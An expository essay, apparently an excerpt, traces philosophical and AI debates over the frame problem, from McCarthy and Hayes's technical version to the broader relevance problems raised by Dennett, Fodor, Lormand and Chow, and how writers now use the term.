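The complaint about AI's supposed failure applied to actual philosophers. Dennett observed that Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both philosophical opponents of AI, were tempted to declare the field dead and blame the frame problem. He noted that Dreyfus's 1972 book never mentions the problem, though many of its criticisms come close, and asked whether the problem might be the "smoking pistol" Dreyfus had been looking for.

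The confusion is clearer in Gryz, who doubted in 2013 that the technical problem was more or less solved. If it was, Gryz asked, where were the thinking machines it had prevented anyone from building? This treats the narrow problem as the only obstacle to building them. A logic can represent unchanged facts well and still be part of a machine that cannot think, so the absence of thinking machines in 2013 was not evidence about whether the technical problem had been solved.

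McDermott argued that most programs already handled what he called the computational aspect of the frame problem, which is how to work out an action's consequences without going through everything the action leaves unchanged. They did this by the sleeping-dog strategy. In a 1987 passage that McCarthy quotes in *The Frame Problem Today*, McDermott also called the frame problem "mainly a problem for the logicist approach", meaning the attempt to build AI on formal logic, and remarked that AI practitioners did not know about the problem.

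McCarthy rejected McDermott's argument. He replied that practitioners were unaware of the problem because they were not very ambitious. They built systems with a fixed set of properties, he said, so they never faced the hard case of a machine that must learn about new ones. He thanked McDermott for "expressing all these misconceptions" because they gave him a reason to spell out points he had thought obvious.

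One of these was that a proof about a long sequence of actions can be short when the actions fall into natural classes, such as moving blocks. He expected someone to answer with what he called a "damnfool complexity theorem", showing that one might have to trace every property through the whole sequence if it were completely random which actions affected which properties. He did not mind, because people could not easily tell what had changed in such a world either.

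McDermott and McCarthy disagreed about why the philosophers' problem did not threaten AI. McDermott relied on the programs that already worked, while McCarthy thought they worked only because their builders had left out the hard part. McCarthy's explanation is better, and it supports the philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard. Under the sleeping-dog strategy, the robot updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It does not update the position of the spoon, which is not part of its goal, so its record of where the spoon is becomes false. In a small domain, a designer can foresee the spoon and provide for it. Philosophers such as Dreyfus replied that AI's successes came from such domains, where the facts that might matter were fixed in advance.

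McCarthy also had an answer to the worry about relevance. Haugeland had discussed how a translator knows whether "pen" means a writing instrument or a child's playpen. McCarthy replied that a program could pursue both meanings at once, and that one would quickly lead to a plausible scene while the other would lead nowhere. He recommended storing associations in a hash table, where the program calculates an item's location from its name and can go straight to it. He thought this would make it possible to find the relevant facts quickly among millions of irrelevant ones.

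This reply is better than the philosophers usually allowed. It would have saved Dennett's first robot, which needed only to look up what was on the wagon. The encyclopedia answers such suggestions with the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. The mystery, on this view, is how a mind could work out that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins. The robot's plan already mentions the wagon, so there is no mystery in that case. The encyclopedia's answer is stronger when the useful fact is several associations away. If each fact links to a hundred others, three steps can lead to a million facts, and fast access to each does not settle which links to follow.

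McDermott also pointed out that people miss consequences. A chess novice can have all the information needed to see that a move loses the queen and still make it. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a robot consider everything relevant, but a weak one to Dennett, who had made the same point. He described people who carefully plan how to move a piano and then get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggested that clever people may seldom paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and check their progress as they go. That would still require them to remember the right story at the right time. Lormand thinks the philosophers' problems are only superficially related to the original frame problem, but he accepts that somebody must address them if human thought is to be explained as computation.

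### Whose problem is it?

The two sides disagreed less about blame than the titles suggest. McDermott declared AI innocent, and Dennett had already written that AI deserved credit for a discovery, not an accusation of a crime. Dennett called the frame problem, in its broad sense, "everyone's problem", since it faces anyone who thinks there must be some explanation of how people think. In his view, only dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, escape it, and they do so by refusing to ask how the mind does anything.

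McCarthy had reached a similar view in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, using the example of spilled coffee. He supposed that physicists could predict a spill exactly, given careful measurements of the cup, the liquid and the table. He then imagined a news report that three fellows of a research centre at Stanford had been scalded to death when one of them knocked over a cup. Everyone knows, without measuring anything, that this cannot happen. This knowledge is not psychology, because it concerns the physical world and would be the same for a robot, and it is not part of physics as physicists conceive it. McCarthy allowed that the particular facts might be too specialised for philosophy, but he thought that philosophers could properly study how anyone represents such knowledge.

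Dennett and McCarthy disagreed about what would count as success. Dennett wanted to know how people solve the problem. He coined the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that works well but is profoundly unlike anything in biology, as wheels are unlike legs. He suspected that every current proposal, including McCarthy's circumscription, was a cognitive wheel. In his view, even if a robot used circumscription to get about safely in the real world, psychologists might learn nothing from it except that people jump to conclusions, which they already knew. Dennett took McCarthy's defence to be that a formal account makes clear what any reasoner has to achieve, whether it has a brain or a processor, and he thought it deserved to be taken seriously. McCarthy objected to Dennett's description of reasoning with "other things being equal" as distinctively human, writing that it was no more so than logic.

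This difference removes much of the threat for an engineer, since a robot with cognitive wheels still works, but not for Fodor, whose subject was the human mind. McCarthy still wanted philosophers to be involved. He ended his 1984 reply to Haugeland by asking him to keep formulating problems for AI and to look for the simplest examples that seemed difficult. He wrote that the lack of sharp challenges was one reason people kept making programs with the same weaknesses.

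## Did the 1996 volume and later work settle what the frame problem is?

The first International Workshop on Human and Machine Cognition, held in Pensacola, Florida, in 1989, led to two books on the frame problem. *Reasoning agents in a dynamic world* (Ford and Hayes, 1991) contained the first set of papers, and *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* followed in 1996. Between the two books, several of the people involved argued in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal of short papers and replies. Philosophers and AI researchers were now answering each other directly, but they ended up with more definitions of the frame problem than they had started with.

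### Induction and the family of frame problems

In one dispute, Hayes rejected Fetzer's claim, made in the 1991 collection, that the frame problem is an instance of Hume's problem of induction. The claim fails for Dennett's robot, which has a perfect table of probabilities and still faces the frame problem. The narrow problem is also separate from induction.

Suppose a designer knows for certain everything that can change a block's colour. She no longer has to answer Hume's doubts about induction, but she still has to get this knowledge into the machine without writing a thousand frame axioms. She could also write the assumption that colours persist as a single default rule without having any justification for it, so solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Fetzer's argument works better as a reminder that a default rule doesn't supply its own justification. It is reasonable to assume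 that a block will keep its colour overnight but not that a cup of coffee will keep its temperature, and a designer can learn this only from experience.

Hayes began the *Psycoloquy* exchange in 1992 with a summary of the collection, and the philosopher Jaap van Brakel replied with a "family of frame problems". Harnad (1993) reports in *Problems, Problems* that the family had ten named members, including the persistence, ramification, qualification, planning, holism and relevance problems, followed by "and so on". Van Brakel then added problems that contributors to the collection had connected with the frame problem. The AI researcher Lynn Stein had supplied "the larger, and uglier, counterfactual validity problem", which concerns what would have happened if things had been different. Ford and Hayes had supplied the problem of stating adequate "laws of motion", and Hayes had defined the frame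 problem itself in almost the same words in 1973.

Van Brakel thought the frame problem was a special case of the problem of describing something completely. Hayes and Ford regarded many of the problems as distinct, named a few more, and called their reply *Effective Descriptions Need Not Be Complete*. That title fairly describes what default rules achieve, since they spare the programmer from listing everything that might stop a phone call. Van Brakel's diagnosis fits Reiter's successor state axioms better, since each must cover every possible cause of a change. The exchange continued into 1993 with little sign of agreement. Fetzer called one paper *Van Brakel's Position Appears to be Incoherent*, and van Brakel later published *Unjustified Coherence*.

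Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, joked that the growing list of problems was reminiscent of a frame problem, then proposed another candidate, the symbol grounding problem. This is the problem of how a system's symbols can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. Harnad thought that purely symbolic programs were like books, whose sentences are about something only because readers understand them. People credit such a program with understanding a room because its inferences match their own, until it behaves as if everything in the room ceased to exist when somebody left. They then realise that they had read too much into it. In his view, adding more sentences to the program only postpones the next surprise, and the symbols have to be connected to a robot's own ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for.

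This explains why such failures are startling, but it probably doesn't identify the frame problem correctly. A program that can't infer that the furniture is still there after somebody leaves the room lacks a rule of persistence, and a programmer can add one without giving the program eyes or hands. Dennett's first robot had a body and could pull a wagon, but it still brought the bomb out along with the wagon.

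### The technical problem in the 1996 volume

In his opening essay for *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited*, Pylyshyn found that writers since 1987 had mostly thought the problem could be solved only piecemeal, in special circumstances, with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but carry no guarantee. Some had also called a solution unnecessary, arguing that people do not solve the problem either and get by with planning that is, in Dennett's phrase, "good enough for government work". This argument makes sense only for a very demanding version of the broad problem, such as Fodor's. People do know that walls keep their colour when somebody moves a wagon, and a machine needs some way to represent this too.

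Morgenstern, then a researcher at IBM, was harsher about the technical work. She wrote that the frame problem remained unsolved after more than 25 years, and that virtually all research on it had been "fundamentally flawed". She did not oppose the use of logic in AI, and regretted that the failure was strengthening the case of those who did. She defined the problem as "efficiently determining which things remain the same in a changing world". This is about unchanged facts, as in 1969, but "efficiently" adds the machine's speed, which Hayes had insisted was irrelevant. So even a specialist in the logic of action used the term somewhat differently from Hayes.

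Morgenstern also asked whether a program whose prediction fails can explain what must have gone wrong earlier, in a passage that Hosier (2001) quotes in an online student discussion. In the field's usual example, somebody parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. A logic that puts off every change as long as possible gets the Yale shooting problem right, but here it implies that the car was stolen just before the owner returned. This is a good case of the "unsolving" that Janlert warned against.

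In 1994 Morgenstern and Stein had proposed a different preference, for histories in which events happen for a reason. The shot is a reason for Fred's death, but nothing in the story is a reason for the gun to become unloaded. Even so, Morgenstern referred to "the miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action today" on a panel in ETAI's *Reasoning about Actions and Change*, an online forum for researchers. Elsewhere she blamed the scarcity of nonmonotonic reasoning in industry mainly on researchers preferring difficult toy problems to useful ones they could solve. She had worked on a useful problem herself, helping to build a system that answered questions about medical insurance.

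Shanahan's book came out a year after Morgenstern's chapter, and his later verdict that the technical problem is more or less solved is hard to reconcile with hers. They differ partly because they use different standards. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan counts solutions that are adequate for research in logic-based AI. Morgenstern's definition also requires the machine to work out efficiently what has stayed the same.

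### Lormand's case for the AI side

The philosopher Lormand gave the strongest defence of the AI researchers. In 1990 he argued that the problems raised by Dennett, Haugeland and Fodor resembled the original frame problem only superficially, and that slight changes to familiar AI methods would solve all three. He returned to the subject in *The Holorobophobe's Dilemma*, his chapter in the 1996 volume. If he was right, the philosophers had given no reason to belittle the logicians' work, and the problems they raised were not especially deep.

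On this view, Dennett asked what to ignore, Haugeland asked how to keep track of side effects efficiently, and Fodor asked how to keep out what Lormand calls "kooky" concepts, such as "fridgeon". None of these questions is about how to do without frame axioms.

Hayes proposed a thought experiment that is a good test of whether these are really different problems. He imagined a magic computer that could instantly tell whether a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, and pointed out that the frame problem would remain because it concerns which axioms to include. Stephens (2008), in *How to Stop Thinking*, quotes the passage but finds Hayes's irritation with Fodor hard to understand. He considers the computational version an obvious extension of the original, since the whole purpose of frame axioms is to limit the processing that follows. This is a mistake, because frame axioms add to the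 conclusions a program can draw. The magic computer would let Dennett's R1D1 finish its pointless proofs and reach the one about the bomb in time to change its plan, but without frame axioms it still could not prove what colour the painted block is after the move.

The first half of Lormand's argument therefore holds for Dennett's problem but is less convincing for Haugeland's and Fodor's. Lormand wrote in 1998 that Haugeland's problem includes the ramification and qualification problems. Like the original frame problem, these are partly about how to represent actions, and a faster machine would not remove them. It also would not settle which vocabulary makes inertia a sensible assumption, which was Fodor's point.

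For the second half, Lormand relied on heuristic search and on ideas about memory that AI and psychology had used for years. Using such a method, R1D1 might start from the goal of keeping the battery intact and search for things that could destroy a battery. It would reach bombs within a step or two, then work out where the bomb would be after the move. It would never reach the colour of the walls, so it would avoid the task that ruined R2D1, labelling such facts irrelevant. To handle Haugeland's side effects, the program could keep a record of what rests on each object and check it whenever that object moves. Shanahan's single definition would deal with fridgeons.

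The method plausibly works for one room with a wagon in it, because somebody has already linked batteries to bombs and objects to what they carry. People have useful links like these for almost any subject, and it is not obvious that a slight change to a familiar method would supply them.

### Chow's six problems

Chow presses this objection against Lormand and two later philosophers, Richard Samuels and Peter Carruthers. He first separates six problems that share the name:

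- The AI Frame Problem is how to represent compactly that an action leaves most properties unchanged.
- The Update Problem is which beliefs to revise when new information arrives.
- The Generalized Relevance Problem is which of all the things one knows bear on the task at hand.
- The Computational Relevance Problem is how to limit what one considers, so that thinking ends in a reasonable time.
- The Epistemological Relevance Problem is how one manages to consider mostly what is relevant.
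- The Representational Relevance Problem is how to organise knowledge so that the right part of it is within reach.

The time limit matters because almost any belief can be relevant to any other. A football result, for example, can bear on a belief about the beer in a friend's fridge. Checking every belief separately for relevance to the task would be slow, and checking every combination would take far longer, since even twenty beliefs form more than a million.

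Chow accepts that heuristics can keep thinking within bounds, but he objects that a quick method doesn't necessarily find the right things. For example, someone could limit any decision by considering only the top three items on their grocery list, which would be very fast and almost always useless. An explanation of human thought has to account for people's success as well as their speed.

Most of the proposed heuristics do not do this. Carruthers borrowed his from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose rules work best for choosing between two options that a person knows little about. Chow replies that people often have many options and know them well. Another proposal was satisficing, or accepting the first result that is good enough, but this does not explain how the mind sets the standard or recognises that a result has met it. Samuels and Lormand also pointed to working programs that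 find what they need quickly. Chow answers that the programmers had decided beforehand which information mattered for which task, and that their ability to decide this is what needs explaining.

That is a good reply to the programs Lormand could have cited in the 1990s. It is weaker against programs that learn which facts go together, as present language models do, because nobody lists the relevant facts for them. One would still have to explain why the learning produces useful connections.

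Chow's own explanation uses the example of someone searching a large bookcase for something to read about Sherlock Holmes. If the books are arranged by author, the reader can look for Doyle. If they are arranged by genre, the reader can pass over *Pride and Prejudice* and slow down at *Murder on the Orient Express*. If they are in random order, no method is much better than luck. Chow concludes that heuristics bring up helpful information only because human memory is already organised helpfully. He suggests that memory may be a network of mental files in which activity spreads from one file to others, and that its connections are useful because they reflect how things are connected in the world. He calls this only a gesture toward a solution.

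Chow's view is also closer to Lormand's than the criticism implies, since Lormand had appealed to memory as well as search. They differ mainly over how much remains to be done. Lormand held that familiar methods were nearly sufficient, whereas Chow thinks cognitive science still does not understand the organisation that makes those methods work. Chow's assessment is more accurate, but his argument does not undermine Lormand's other claim, that the philosophers changed the subject. Chow sets the original problem aside as of little concern to philosophy, though he thinks it somewhat resembles the question of how people organise knowledge, because both are about representation.

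Chow concludes that people do not solve the Epistemological Relevance Problem at all. One thing can be relevant to another before anyone knows it. For example, the motions of objects on earth were relevant to the motions of the planets long before Newton showed how. Dietrich and Fields had made the same point against Fodor.

But this conclusion depends on changing the problem. Chow first defines the task as considering mostly relevant things, but when he argues that people fail, he treats it as considering everything relevant. A driver who thinks only about the ice on the road and the car in front does well at the first task, even if she overlooks a worn tyre and so fails at the second. Nobody reliably considers everything relevant, but people often consider mostly relevant things, and Chow's account of memory is really an attempt to explain how they do it.

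### How writers use the term now

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the technical problem and the "epistemological frame problem" in separate sections. McCarthy had asked for the two problems to have separate names, and these come close, but both keep the word "frame". The word "epistemological" is also unfortunate, because McCarthy had used it for the part of AI that includes the narrow, technical problem. In a 2009 version of the entry that Chow quotes, the epistemological problem is how the sentence-like representations of classical AI could capture open-ended, context-sensitive relevance. Chow points out that his own Epistemological Relevance Problem differs from both.

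Others, such as Seager in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, write of frame problems in the plural. Seager regards the technical problem as solved but says that several "philosophical" ones remain, all of which come from the difficulty of detecting relevance. He develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotions are nature's solution, because they direct attention quickly to what matters. Fear might well have kept R1's attention on the bomb, but R1 would still have had to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon.

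Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, drops the distinction. He defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in a given context. This definition contains nothing about axioms or what an action leaves unchanged, so Reiter's 1991 solution would not even partly solve the problem as Wheeler defines it. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, also means the broad problem, and wants AI researchers to return to it after interest faded in the 1990s. Logicians who write about successor state axioms still mean by "the frame problem" what McCarthy and Hayes meant in 1969.
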